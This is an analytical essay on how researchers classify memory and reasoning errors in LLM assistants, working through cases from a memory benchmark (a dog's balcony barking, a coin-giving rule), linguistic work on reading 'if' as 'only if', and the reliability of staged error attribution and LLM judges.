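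Of the 100 questions in the Hard set, 51 expect a "no". Some of their essays may still express exclusivity, because the ban does not cover every word for it. For example, the generator's instructions include a corgi who eats from a red bowl only when there are guests. In the sample essay, he eats "exclusively" from it on certain days, and the bowl comes out "specifically" on crowded evenings. Whether an essay excludes the alternatives therefore depends on how the generator phrased it.

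There are signs that Nacho and Marek come from this set. The instructions suggest linking phrases such as "By then" and "Most of the time it happens". Marek's memory starts with "By the time" and has him "usually ready" to give the coin, and Nacho's has him "usually" beginning on the balcony. This is weak evidence, because a summariser could also have changed "only when" to "usually" by itself. But if they do come from this set, the "original asserted information" in the appendix is the rule from which the generator wrote the essay, and the memory system never received the word "only". The memory would then be a faithful summary of a vague essay, and the benchmark would be at fault.

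Garg and colleagues do not state which version each case comes from. Their public dataset keeps the two versions in separate folders, so looking up Nacho's essay there would show which version that case comes from.

### When "if" means "only if"

Perhaps the model should have supplied the missing "only" itself, as people often do. In 1971 the linguists Geis and Zwicky called this habit conditional perfection. Their example was "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Taken literally, the sentence doesn't say what happens if the lawn isn't mown, but listeners tend to infer that there will be no money, and so treat "if" as "if and only if". *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) points out that even "If Alex comes to the party, Chris comes too" can sound like "if and only if" with no further context.

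But people don't always read "if" as "only if". *Conditional Strengthening* (von Fintel, 2001) collects sentences that nobody reads this way, such as "If John quits, he will be replaced", which doesn't imply that John will keep his job if he stays. Even the lawn offer doesn't reliably exclude other chores. Someone who wants the money but hates mowing could reasonably ask about cleaning the garage. Von Fintel argues that listeners draw a weaker inference from such sentences, that the outcome does not happen in at least one relevant situation, because a speaker who thought it would happen no matter what would have had little reason to attach a condition. If an aunt offers a mediocre student five dollars for a B in history, the student can expect to be paid for an A too, but not for another C.

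A listener can fairly read "if" as a full "only if" when they can expect a complete list of conditions. In an example von Fintel takes from an earlier paper by Cornulier, a rule allows people to sit in a certain seat if they are disabled or over 70. The rule's writer knew all the qualifying groups and could not add any later, so a passenger can assume there are no others.

Cariani and Rips, in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, tested how much encouragement people need to read "if" as "only if". About 32 students per experiment read short exchanges. In one, Mary says that if John understood Chapter 5, he did well on the test. The students then judged whether John's doing well implied that he had understood the chapter, which follows only if there was no other way to do well. Asking Mary for *all* the ways he could have done well made no reliable difference, even when the students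 were also told that she knew all of them and was willing to share them. Participants reliably took "if" as "only if" when Mary added that this was "the ONLY way", or when she began with "Here are ALL of them". Experiments of this size can miss small effects, but if an explicit request for a complete answer isn't enough to produce the "only if" reading, a casual essay about a terrier probably isn't enough either.

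*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) reports much more perfection. The study tested 313 people in four languages. In a typical item, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn was not mowed. Participants were asked whether, based on what Mary said, it was true that Paul got the money. They gave the "only if" answer more than 88% of the time. This item resembles the promises that Cariani and Rips left out of their experiments because earlier research had found that promises and threats suggest "only if" by default. Some participants may also have meant only that Mary's words gave no reason to think Paul had been paid. The 88% figure probably doesn't carry over to descriptions of a pet's habits.

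The same study covered 25 language models. Twelve, including GPT-5 and three Claude models, mostly took "if" literally. Eight others, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, took it as "if and only if" everywhere, even in sentences like "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there either way. The model that answered *MemFail*'s questions, gpt-5-mini, was not in the study. If gpt-5-mini reads conditionals as GPT-5 did, it won't infer an "only" that a summary has dropped.

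The word "usually" also counts against adding "only". Von Fintel quotes John Stuart Mill's example of a man who says he saw some of your children today. You may infer that he didn't see them all, since he would otherwise have said so. In the same way, "usually" suggests "not always", so a model that added "only" would be going against what its own evidence suggests. Mill's inference assumes that the speaker knows the facts and chooses words carefully. A summarising model may not do so, but the answering model can't check this.

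### Marek's coin and Eldra's leaves

"When" and "only when" also support different answers. Write C for the condition and B for the behaviour:

| Wording | As a rule | If C is true | If C is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| He does it when C | C → B | "Yes" follows | "No" needs an extra "only" |
| He does it only when C | B → C | "Yes" needs something more | "No" follows |

*MemFail* scores both kinds of wording as though the rule worked in both directions.

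Marek's "only" rule excludes someone who has known him for six years, but it does not promise a coin to everyone who has known him for eight, just as a club that admits only adults need not admit every adult. His memories make such a promise even less likely, because he carries a single coin and gives such things out "sparingly". The expected "yes" therefore doesn't follow even from the original fact. In the retrieved memory, he is "usually ready" to offer the coin after seven years, so the answer "Probably — but not guaranteed" is close to a paraphrase of it.

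Marek should come off the list of reasoning failures, because the model did not misuse its evidence. The label has some support, since the memory retained the seven-year threshold, the person asking had passed it, and the judge's instructions require a "yes" when the condition is met. A user might also prefer a plain answer, but that is a matter of style.

Eldra's case has the opposite problem. The original fact about her doesn't include the word "only", yet the diagnosis refers to an "autumn-only condition" and the expected answer is a flat "no". By von Fintel's weaker inference, mentioning autumn suggests only that she doesn't make bookmarks all year round, so she might still make them in March.

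Her memories, which Garg and colleagues describe without quoting in full, seem to have even less to do with the date. She can weave autumn foliage at any time of year, since leaves pressed in October can be made into bookmarks in March. March is also autumn in Melbourne, and the published case gives no location.

So "maybe" was a defensible answer, but the model gave a poor reason for it, that she might have bookmarks left over.

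### If Nacho sometimes barks elsewhere

The Nacho label has more in its favour. Replacing "only when" with "usually" adds a term to the earlier formula for the chance of a performance. Let u be the probability that he goes up, b the probability that he performs once he is up, and e the probability that he performs without going up:

P(routine) = u × b + (1 − u) × e

The word "only" means that e is zero. In the earlier illustration, Nacho is downstairs for 100 deliveries, goes up for 20 of them and performs for 18 of those 20. If e is 10%, the other 80 deliveries add 8 performances, for a total of 26. The total would have to be above 50 to justify "probably", which would require e to be more than 40%.

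"Usually" shows neither that e is that high nor that it is low. Suppose that, of a different 100 visitors, 90 arrive when Nacho is already on the balcony and 10 when he is downstairs. He performs for 81 of the 90. Of the 10, he performs for 5 without leaving the ground floor. About 94% of his performances then begin on the balcony, so "usually" is true even though e is 50%. A summary that replaces "only" with "usually" therefore loses the value of e, which the question depends on.

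However, the question is whether he will start "his upstairs balcony barking routine". Read strictly, barking by the front door would not count, and e drops out again. The memory names the balcony, and the model treated the balcony as required. "Usually" would have allowed it to predict the full routine at the front door, but it predicted that Nacho would go upstairs first and justified this with a habit that is in neither memory. Restoring the "only" would not supply that habit.

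The word "usually" may still have influenced the answer. It describes a tendency rather than a strict rule, which could have led the model to give a forecast ("probably") instead of a yes or no. We can't tell from one published answer how much the wording mattered.

Nacho's case is therefore also mixed, though it is a better example than Eldra's. The model added an unsupported transition, as Garg and colleagues found, but the memory it used was incorrect by the standard they applied to Pixel.

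This does little to weaken the comparison of memory systems, because there are almost no reasoning failures on the tasks that matter most to it. It matters more to anyone who wants to use the three published cases as examples of bad reasoning from good evidence, because none of them is a clear example.

An experimenter could test the effect of the lost word by changing "usually begins" to "begins only when he is on the balcony", leaving the rest of the prompt alone, and collecting many answers to each version. If the model has Nacho go upstairs about as often with "only" as with "usually", the fault lies in its reasoning. If it does so much less often with "only", the wording of the memory is mostly at fault, and the essay would show whether the summariser or the benchmark was responsible for that wording.

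## How researchers categorise these errors

Researchers would not agree on a name for the model's mistake even if Nacho's memory had kept the word "only". Many schemes sort errors by whether they occurred when the system wrote the memory, when it searched for it, or when the model used it. Others sort by the type of faulty inference, such as confusing a date or failing to connect two facts. The added trip upstairs fits easily into the first kind of scheme, which groups together everything that goes wrong after a good retrieval, but it is hard to classify by inference because none of the main schemes has a category for adding an event when the evidence was already enough to answer the question.

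### Sorting by stage

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen types of error in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a set of documents and adds the best passages to the model's prompt. The types fall under four stages: chunking, which splits documents into passages; retrieval; reranking, in which a second model reorders the passages and the system drops the lowest-ranked; and generation, in which the answering model writes its reply. Leung and colleagues illustrate each type with a real error from a pipeline they built to resemble those used in industry.

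Eight of the types belong to generation, and two of these could cover Nacho. Fabricated content is information that isn't in the passages, even though they answer the question. In one example, the model invents a history of Parkinson's disease for a patient who had been generally healthy. Misinterpretation means the model misuses or misrepresents a passage. For instance, when the model was asked for the sentences of two defendants, it gave one man's sentence and the other's right to appeal.

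To test whether software could apply these labels, Leung and colleagues annotated 406 answers themselves and confirmed that 377 were wrong. For each wrong answer, they marked the earliest stage at fault, then one or more error types within that stage. Their automatic classifier chooses the stage mainly by fixed rules, and the type by asking an LLM judge ten times and taking the most common reply. It matched the human choice of stage 57.8% of the time and of type 40.3% of the time. The judge was far more consistent than accurate, with at least nine of its ten replies naming the same type for 541 of the 832 errors in the English test set.

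The classifier also assigned too many errors to generation. It put 122 of the 377 errors there, and the annotators agreed on only 62 of them. An automatic count of reasoning failures could therefore include many errors that began at earlier stages. In the full set of 832, the classifier assigned 272 errors to generation, labelling 178 of them (about two-thirds) as misinterpretation and 34 as fabricated content. The misinterpretation label is so broad that it is not much more informative than "reasoning failure".

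*Doctor-RAG* (2026) has a shorter list, designed for automatic repair, in which each type of error allows only a particular repair. A format error is a correct answer in the wrong form. A retriever error occurs when a sensible search misses the evidence, and a search error occurs when flawed reasoning sends the search in the wrong direction. A reasoning error is a wrong conclusion from sufficient evidence. The scheme lists "unsupported assumptions" under search errors. For example, it would be a search error if an agent assumed that Nacho was on his way upstairs and searched for notes on what he does there, but a reasoning error if the agent made that assumption after reading the right notes.

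The third scheme comes from a benchmark for memories that users never state. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CUE-Mem*, test whether a system can work out that someone has a cat, say, from meowing in the background of voice messages. They describe six kinds of failure:

- The system loses a detail when it turns an image or sound into text.
- It stores several clues but doesn't connect them across conversations.
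- It fails to retrieve the evidence.
- It retrieves the evidence along with distracting material, or retrieves only the distractions.
- The model has the evidence but overlooks it or combines it wrongly, which they call an evidence-use failure. (Other researchers call something similar a utilisation failure.)
- The model makes a specific claim when the history is insufficient, or refuses to answer when it is adequate.

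The last category, "unsupported inference or refusal-calibration error", doesn't fit Nacho's case despite its name. It covers unsupported claims only when the history is insufficient, and the answer key treats Nacho's history as sufficient. The category also combines claiming too much with refusing too often, which require opposite changes in how cautious the model is.

Hu and colleagues intend the categories to overlap and use them to explain selected cases, so they do not report how often each one occurs. Their published Fleiss' kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) measures agreement among three people reviewing the benchmark's conversations, not agreement on the failure categories.

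One of their cases shows why it helps to first identify whether an error arose in retrieval or in reasoning. A user often talks about maps and travel, while photography books keep appearing at the edge of the user's pictures. When asked where this person would like to spend a weekend, a model chose a travel bookshop over an art-book fair. The top five search results had included none of the four relevant clues, although the mistake looks like a plausible inference taken too far. When a different index returned three of the clues, the model chose the fair.

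### Sorting by the faulty inference

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) combine both approaches in *MEMGUARD*, which presents a memory system that stores facts, events and rules separately. To find out which errors such a system needed to prevent, they took 300 wrong answers that existing systems had given to questions about long conversations and had GPT-5.2 sort them into nineteen categories.

The first division is whether the conversation contained the answer. If it did, the judge works backwards to find where the answer was lost. It checks whether someone could derive the right answer from the retrieved memories, then from the whole store, then from the original conversation. If the retrieved memories were enough, the judge decides whether a better retriever or a better reasoner would have prevented the error. In the second case, it chooses one of four labels:

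| Label | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal reasoning failure | Mishandles order, recency or duration | The user lived in New York in 2021 and moved to Austin in 2023; the model answers "New York" |
| Multi-hop reasoning failure | Has all the facts but doesn't connect them | Alice manages Bob, who works in London; the model can't say which office Alice's report works in |
| Semantic misinterpretation | Misreads a word or phrase | The user is "done" with a keto diet; the model thinks they completed it, but they gave it up |
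| Generalisation error | Applies a fact too widely, or fails to apply a rule to a clear case | The user dislikes coriander in savoury dishes; the model reports no food restrictions |

None of these categories fits the Nacho answer well. The closest is a generalisation error, since the balcony rule did not lead the model to answer "no". But the model applied the rule when it sent Nacho to the balcony before he barked. It also connected the rule with his position, which is why its answer needed the stairs.

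"Hallucinated reasoning chain" is a much better description, but the first division reserves it for errors on questions that the conversation can't answer. In these errors, the model invents intermediate steps to get from weak evidence to a confident answer. In Ha and colleagues' example, a user has mentioned that commuting takes time. The model infers that the user dislikes commuting, then that the user prefers remote work, and answers with a firm yes. Nacho's trip upstairs is an invented intermediate step, like the dislike of commuting, and the category excludes his case only because his question is supposed to have an answer.

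The doubts about Nacho's memory make even that uncertain. If the essay said "only" and the summary dropped it, a strict judge would say the memories no longer support "no" and would attribute the failure to an "abstraction error" at the writing stage. If the essay never excluded barking elsewhere, the conversation doesn't settle the question, and the error falls on the same side of the scheme as the invented chains. The same answer can therefore receive any of three labels, depending on whether the essay included "only", a word the answering model never saw.

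It might not receive the right label there either. For unanswerable questions, the judge first checks whether any stored memory, even a loosely related one, could be the source of the answer. If so, it attributes the error to the writing stage. Retrieved memories are also stored memories, so an error that builds on anything the model retrieved should normally be attributed to writing at this first check. Under a literal reading of the instructions, even the commuting example would not receive the label it illustrates. Ha and colleagues found that 97.7% of errors on unanswerable questions arose when the system wrote its memories, but the order of the checks may account for some of that figure.

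They also report that people agreed with 93% of the detailed labels, far above the 40.3% that Leung and colleagues found, but the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. Leung and colleagues chose labels themselves and compared them with the classifier's, whereas the 93% appears to be how often people accepted a label the judge had already given. Accepting a reasonable label is easier than choosing the same one independently, especially when there are nineteen to choose from.

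#### Counting hops

Extra steps are the whole subject of Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*. Their questions require facts from several documents, such as whether the directors of two films come from the same country. They compare the number of hops a model makes with the number the question needs:

N_model > N_gold

Researchers call it overhopping when a model adds reasoning steps, or hops, beyond those a question needs. The extra hops can come after the necessary ones ("trailing irrelevance") or before and among them ("early irrelevance"). The seven categories also include too few hops, the right number of hops with some of them wrong, a misread question, and fully correct reasoning. Researchers separately mark repetition and needless detail as "overthinking".

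Yadav and colleagues gave 240 questions from three datasets to six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and annotated the answers by hand. Removing questions whose documents lacked the answer left 1,080 outputs. Overhopping was the most persistent failure across models and datasets. On questions that needed four hops, early irrelevance affected 73% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 45% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Early irrelevance also accompanied wrong answers more often than trailing irrelevance did. These models are well behind current ones, so the rates are probably out of date, but the categories don't depend on the rates.

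Yadav and colleagues define a hop as a step in which the model takes evidence from a document it hasn't used before. A model that checks a second source for no good reason has overhopped, even if everything it reports is true. An invented event, such as a dog's unnecessary trip upstairs, doesn't count as a hop because it comes from no document, so a model could invent five of them without overhopping.

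Earlier drafts of the scheme came closer to capturing these errors. The first had four loose labels, including "faulty reasoning", which explicitly covered unsupported claims but became a catch-all. Annotators could not apply the labels consistently. The second had ten categories, several of which mentioned "hallucinated" hops, but annotators confused early hallucinations with incomplete reasoning and misread questions. Agreement rose with each revision, both in raw terms and after correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa. The final scheme is more reliable partly because annotators count documents, which is easier than judging whether a step has enough support.

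Yadav and colleagues also had gpt-4.1-mini apply the final categories. Its agreement with the human labels ranged from 46.6% to 92.6%, depending on the model and dataset. Agreement was highest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the simplest dataset, where most models reasoned fully correctly about 80% of the time. A judge that labelled every answer there "fully correct" would therefore have agreed with people about 80% of the time for most models. On MuSiQue, the hardest dataset, agreement ranged from 46.6% to 78.3%.

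#### A map of the field

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, sort the research literature rather than individual answers, so there is no agreement between annotators to measure. They sort it by the kind of reasoning, separating embodied reasoning, about physical objects and space, from informal judgement and formal logic. They also sort it by the kind of failure, which can be fundamental to how current models work, limited to an application, or a lack of robustness, where small changes to a question change the answer.

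The Nacho example could fit several categories on the first axis. The question involves spatial relations, which Song and colleagues put under physical commonsense, but the model knew that the balcony was upstairs and how a dog would get there. "Specific logical relations" would fit if the model had misunderstood the exclusive condition "only when". The closest category is probably compositional reasoning, which covers failures where a model has each piece of knowledge but can't combine them. The fit isn't exact, because the model did combine the pieces and then added another.

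A single answer isn't enough to place an error on the second axis. If the model sent Nacho upstairs under one wording of the question but left him by the door under another, the problem would be robustness. If it sent him upstairs under every wording, and did the same with cats and children, the problem would probably be more fundamental.

### Where the barking dog fits

The table assumes that the retrieved memories were adequate and that "no" is correct, as Garg and colleagues do.

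| Scheme | Nearest label | Reason | Where it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Reasoning failure | The balcony memory was in the prompt | The label covers hedges and overlooked facts as well |
| *Doctor-RAG* | Reasoning error | The evidence was sufficient and the conclusion wrong | Unsupported assumptions have a place only when they misdirect a search |
| Hu and colleagues | Evidence-use failure | The model had the clue and reached the wrong answer | The model used the clue, then added something to it |
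| Leung and colleagues | Fabricated content, possibly with misinterpretation | The memories don't contain a habit of going up to start barking | The trip itself is a prediction, which no passage could confirm |
| Ha and colleagues | No good fit; generalisation error is nearest | The model had a rule and a clear case, and didn't reach "no" | "Hallucinated reasoning chain" describes the error but applies only to unanswerable questions |
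| Yadav and colleagues | Right number of hops, partly correct | The model used the right memory but drew the wrong conclusion from it | The invented trip isn't a hop |
| Song and colleagues | Compositional reasoning | The answer depends on combining the rule with Nacho's position | The model combined them, then went further |

The stage-based labels agree mostly because their last stage is so broad. A reader could not tell from the label "evidence-use failure" alone that the model had added a claim that a dog climbed the stairs.

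One of Leung and colleagues' own examples also casts doubt on the assumption that "no" is correct. A user asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing. Leung and colleagues call this an abstention failure because the model treated the lack of any mention as proof that the event hadn't happened, when it should have declined to answer. But the expected answer about Nacho also assumes that there was no trip upstairs because none is mentioned. A judge who applied the rule from the company example could mark "no" as wrong along with "probably".

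The two cases differ in how well the answer is supported. Company documents can easily omit a round of fundraising that took place, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that it didn't happen, whereas Nacho's "no" is supported by the default assumption that things stay as they are. But neither scheme's labels include this distinction, and two careful annotators could easily disagree about where it falls.

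### Would a separate category help?

The best argument for a category of unsupported transitions is that the existing labels lead to the wrong fixes. For misinterpretation, Leung and colleagues suggest filtering out noisy passages before they reach the model. Both of Nacho's memories were about the balcony, so a filter would probably have kept them. For fabricated content, Leung and colleagues suggest checking the answer against the sources. That could catch the invented habit of going up to bark, but not the prediction. A grader has to judge how likely the prediction is, and neither label would lead an engineer to add that check.

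Better retrieval doesn't help much with these errors. When Leung and colleagues improved how their pipeline split documents and had it retrieve more passages, total errors fell from 832 to 534, but generation errors rose from 272 to 288. Those labelled as fabricated content rose from 34 to 53.

The error seems to be rare, which is an argument against giving it a new category. The few reasoning failures in *MemFail* did not increase significantly when the system retrieved 20 memories instead of 5, except on a set of questions about people the system had no information about. On those questions, the model sometimes replied that it didn't remember the person and then based its answer on someone else's habits, so it was misapplying a fact about another person rather than inventing an event.

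Rare categories are hard to measure even with a good judge. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 wrong answers contain an unsupported transition. A judge finds 16 of them, but also applies the label to 5% of the other 980, which adds 49. About three-quarters of the 65 labelled answers are then mislabelled, and a monthly change in the total is almost no evidence of whether the model has improved. Real judges may well do worse, given how Leung and colleagues' classifier performed on types that are easier to define.

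How often this error occurs also depends on what people ask. Most benchmark questions have a short factual answer, such as a date or a name, which leaves little room for inventing events. An assistant has many more chances to invent them when it predicts what people will do or decides whether a rule applies in a particular situation. Even a rare error can be serious, for example if a model assumes without evidence that a user has outgrown her peanut allergy.

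A reasonable compromise is to keep the stage as the main label and record the added step underneath it. Ha and colleagues' instructions already allow for this. If no label fits, the judge can propose a new one, but it must explain why the others don't fit and name "the mechanism, not the symptom". It is not allowed to report high confidence in the new label. Their judge could therefore have called Nacho's error an unsupported transition under the existing scheme.

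Having the judge copy out the step ("trot upstairs to the balcony") and note whether the answer depends on it would be even more useful. People can all check whether the step is in the answer, even though they may disagree about whether it is a fabrication, a misinterpretation or a transition. If the first set of categories works poorly, they can also regroup the copied steps without grading every answer again. GRACE, the stricter standard for judging support, goes further by giving individual steps labels such as "Overreaching Claim".

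## Finding the cause by checking each stage in turn

An evaluator can usually find the stage that caused a wrong answer by checking the records of what the memory system stored, what it returned for the question, and what the model then wrote. An evaluator who also knows the original fact can follow it from one stage to the next and see where it disappears. This is staged attribution, and several published rates of reasoning failure come from some version of it.

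### Four checks in order

Garg and colleagues give their LLM judge the question, the expected answer, everything in the store and everything the system returned. For each fact that the answer needs, the judge then works through four checks:

1. Is the fact in the store? If not, this is a storage failure.
2. Does the stored version keep the details that the answer depends on? If not, this is a summary failure.
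3. Did the system return the fact for this question? If not, this is a retrieval failure.
4. Did the model use it to reach the right answer? If not, this is a reasoning failure.

The judge stops at the first "no", which names the failure. A case that passes all four checks counts as correct.

Memory systems summarise before they store, but Garg and colleagues check storage first because most open-source systems do both in a single call and the evaluator sees only the resulting store. They check whether the store contains any trace of the fact, and then whether that trace is good enough. If a system garbles a fact and then saves nothing, the evaluator cannot distinguish the two faults by looking at the store, so they call it a storage failure by convention.

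One case concerns Eldon, who performs a private victory jig after the guildmaster gives him a thumbs-up. In the question, the guildmaster has just given him a thumbs-up during a meeting, and the expected answer is that he will do his jig. The model answered "Unlikely", on the grounds that Eldon is modest and a public jig would be out of character.

The case passes the first two checks because the store held both the jig and the thumbs-up in a usable form. But the system returned only two memories, one about apprentices teasing Eldon for his modesty and the other about the guildmaster's rare thumbs-up. Neither mentions the jig, so the case fails the third check and the judge records a retrieval failure.

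That seems right. The missing memory would have told the model what sets off the jig and that Eldon does it in private. Without it, the model had to guess, and "public" was a fair guess about a meeting. (A private jig in the middle of a meeting is hard to picture, but that is a problem with the answer key.)

### What the first "no" hides

The fourth check runs only on cases that pass the first three, so it never ran on Eldon's case, and nobody had to decide whether the model's guess was reasonable. Because an error counts as a reasoning failure only if the other checks have passed, an answer that combines a garbled memory with an invented event counts only as a memory failure. If the judge had objected to "usually" in Nacho's case, the trip upstairs would not have appeared in the results.

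The hidden cases also affect the totals. If a share r of questions reaches the fourth check, and the model gets a share f of those wrong, then:

reported rate of reasoning failure = r × f

Some questions in *MemFail* need five facts, and the judge runs the fourth check on such a question only if all five facts pass the first three. Suppose each fact has an 80% chance of passing all three, independently of the others. Then r is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A model that mishandles 10% of the questions it has the facts for will show a reasoning-failure rate of 3.3%. With a better memory system, in which each fact has a 95% chance of passing, the same model will show 7.7%. The rate rises because the model has the facts for more questions, even though its reasoning is no worse.

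Evaluators have good reason to trace an error to the earliest stage that failed. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) define the source of an error as the earliest stage that received a needed fact and failed to pass it on. They planted plausible wrong values in the memories of a system that handles text and images. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed, the model cited a corrupted record as its evidence. An evaluator who compared only the answer with the cited record would have found that they matched and missed the earlier fault.

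But the earliest fault isn't always enough to explain the answer. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looks for the "earliest decisive faulty operation", where an operation is a single step such as writing or fetching a memory. A fault is decisive if correcting that operation's output would have made the answer correct, assuming that every later operation then works perfectly. This assumption excludes later reasoning errors from the test. Suppose the summary dropped the balcony rule, but the model would have sent Nacho upstairs even if the rule had been there. Under this definition, the summary is still the decisive fault, although repairing it would leave the user with the same wrong answer. Deng and colleagues acknowledge in a note that real failures can involve several independent faults, and they limit their work to cases with one.

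Garg and colleagues write in the notes to their code that their design lets them "attribute every wrong answer to a concrete architectural cause". Their checks label every wrong answer, but showing that the labelled fault caused the answer requires correcting the fault and asking again. Experiments such as those in *Know It, Act on It* (2026) do this by changing what the model is given.

### Right answers

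The checks can also record a failure when the answer is right. In one case, a conversation had included the false claim that veins look blue because blood without oxygen is blue. When asked what colour blood turns in air, the system retrieved a memory about fortune cookies, but the model correctly answered bright red. Garg and colleagues reasonably count this as a retrieval failure, since the search returned nothing useful. Their failure rates therefore include some cases where the model answered correctly.

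The judge treats bad reasoning more leniently. Mochi, a cat in the same benchmark, takes her catnip mouse to the laundry basket for a nap after she has chased a laser pointer for five minutes without a break. She has just chased it for six. Suppose the model has the full rule but answers, "Yes, the laundry is still warm from the dryer, so she'll want to nap there." The model made up the warm laundry and based its answer on it. The answer will probably still pass the fourth check, because the judge's instructions require a "yes" when the condition is met.

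To pass, a "no" must also cite the condition. "No, Nacho will be asleep by now" should fail because it doesn't mention the balcony. "No, he only does it on the balcony, and the balcony door will be shut" should pass, even if the model invented the shut door. The prompt for this check leaves out the retrieved memories, so the judge can't tell whether any of them mentioned a door.

On questions that require a chain of facts, a program rather than a judge performs the fourth check. It compares the model's choice among five options with the answer key. A model that had every fact but guessed at random would be right a fifth of the time, and the program would record each correct guess as good reasoning.

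A count of reasoning failures therefore leaves out unsupported steps in wrong answers that an earlier check attributed to the memory system, and in answers that happen to be right.

### How far to trust the labels

Garg and colleagues graded 100 examples by hand, which produced 364 labels to compare with the judge's.

| Label | Given by people | Given by the judge | Given by both |
|---|---|---|---|
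| Correct | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Storage failure | 56 | 56 | 54 |
| Summary failure | 52 | 54 | 50 |
| Retrieval failure | 106 | 104 | 104 |
| Reasoning failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People and the judge agreed on 98.4% of cases and disagreed on six. In four of the six, one chose storage and the other chose summary. In the other two, people chose retrieval and the judge chose summary. Agreement is still 97.2% without the 150 cases where nothing went wrong. Garg and colleagues attribute the high agreement to the short entries in their datasets, which make the cases easy to classify.

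The last row is empty, so the sample can't show how many reasoning failures the judge catches. It does provide some evidence about false alarms, because the judge could have wrongly labelled any of 364 cases as a reasoning failure and never did. By a common rule of thumb, zero in 364 is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3/364, or about 0.8%. Reasoning failures are so rare that even this rate could account for a large share of the judge's reasoning labels. A better sample would include many cases that the judge labelled as reasoning failures, and some that people labelled that way without seeing the judge's verdict.

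The high agreement may not carry over to messier material either. Deng and colleagues collected 160 real failures from four memory systems and had five annotators mark the faulty operation and the type of error in each. Their best automatic methods identified the right type in 54% of cases and the right operation in 46%. The task is harder than the one in *MemFail*, because the log of a single failure can run to tens of megabytes and every case in the set is a failure, but it is also closer to what an engineer would face.

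### Do extra memories mislead the model?

The third check has a loophole. A system might return the right memory along with many similar but irrelevant ones that mislead the model. Because the right memory is in the prompt, the case passes, and the judge calls it a reasoning failure even though the search caused the error.

Garg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant memories were misleading the model by raising k, the number of memories the system returns, from 5 to 20. If they were, reasoning failures should have increased, but only one dataset showed a rise. The researchers describe reasoning failures as "close to zero" on the tasks that their conclusions about memory systems depend on.

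This is decent evidence, and in one respect it is stronger than it looks, because where a larger k improves retrieval, more questions reach the fourth check, which should by itself raise the reasoning-failure rate. But the datasets have only about 100 questions, so a rise from one reasoning failure to four could easily be chance. A prompt with five memories can also already contain four irrelevant ones, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would do with a prompt with no irrelevant memories.

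Jiang and colleagues reached a similar result by a different route. They kept the evidence in the prompt and added the two records most similar to the question from among those that the search had ranked too low to return. In a control, they added the two least similar instead. The model got 8% of questions wrong in both conditions, over 320 trials, with a confidence interval of 4 percentage points either way on the difference. Similar records were no more misleading than dissimilar ones. (They would have counted any harm as a retrieval error, which they call "retrieval distraction", and not as an error in the answer.)

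The exception in *MemFail* is a set of questions about people the essays don't describe. For example, an essay describes Yuki Tanaka, who is allergic to shellfish, and the question is whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish. The model should reply that it has no information about Noah. At higher k, the prompt includes more profiles of other people, and the model sometimes uses their details in its answer.

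Garg and colleagues blame the answering model for this, since a competent reader would not conclude that Noah has an allergy because Yuki has one. That is fair, but their definition of retrieval failure also covers memories that are similar to the question but wrong for its context, which describes Yuki's profile well. They note that the problem appears only on a task where all four memory systems do well. This may be partly why it is visible there, because on an easy task most cases reach the fourth check.

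The judge may also undercount these errors. It is instructed to penalise an answer that borrows details from the person in the paired essay, so an answer that borrows from a third person could pass.

### Group chats

Other researchers have found more reasoning failures with simpler checks. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) test eight retrieval and memory systems on synthetic workplace group chats, with 30,000 messages in each of four industries. GPT-5 writes the answers. Each question comes with a gold message, which contains the answer. A wrong answer counts as a retrieval failure if the system did not return the gold message, and as a reasoning failure if it did. The judge therefore only has to mark answers right or wrong, which it did correctly in 99 of the 100 cases that Yang and colleagues checked.

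Excluding questions the model should decline to answer, retrieval failures accounted for 41% to 79% of questions, depending on the system, and reasoning failures for 7% to 24%. Yang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck and that current models answer reliably once they have the gold message.

The first conclusion is sound, but the second is too generous. In the system with retrieval failures on 79% of questions, the model had the message for only 21%. Every system had reasoning failures on at least 7% of all questions, so this one's reasoning failed on at least a third of the questions for which the model had the message. The 7% figure looks small mainly because the model so rarely had the message.

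Questions with ambiguous terms remained hard even when retrieval succeeded. People in different jobs use different words for the same thing, or the same word for different things. "Token" can mean a piece of text to someone who works on language models and a login credential to someone who designs systems. In these questions, the asker uses the vocabulary of one job and the gold message uses that of another. With the gold message in the prompt, the model was right less than 40% of the time for nearly every system, whereas it answered most questions about dates correctly. No single message states that the two terms refer to the same thing, so the model has to infer it from who is speaking. A rule against all unstated steps would make these questions impossible to answer.

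### Three probes

In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tested all nine combinations of three ways of writing memories and three ways of searching them on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. GPT-5-mini answered each question with five memories to draw on. They then used three probes to examine what happened between the search and the answer.

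In the first probe, an LLM judge marks each retrieved memory as relevant or not. In the second, the model answers each question twice, with and without the memories, and the judge decides whether the memories helped, did harm or made no difference. With the best combination, the memories helped on 79% of questions.

The third probe sorts the wrong answers into three categories:

- **Retrieval failure:** the system did not supply enough information. This includes cases where the store never had the necessary detail.
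- **Utilisation failure:** at least one relevant memory was in the prompt, and the answer was still wrong.
- **Hallucination:** the answer contradicts the retrieved memories.

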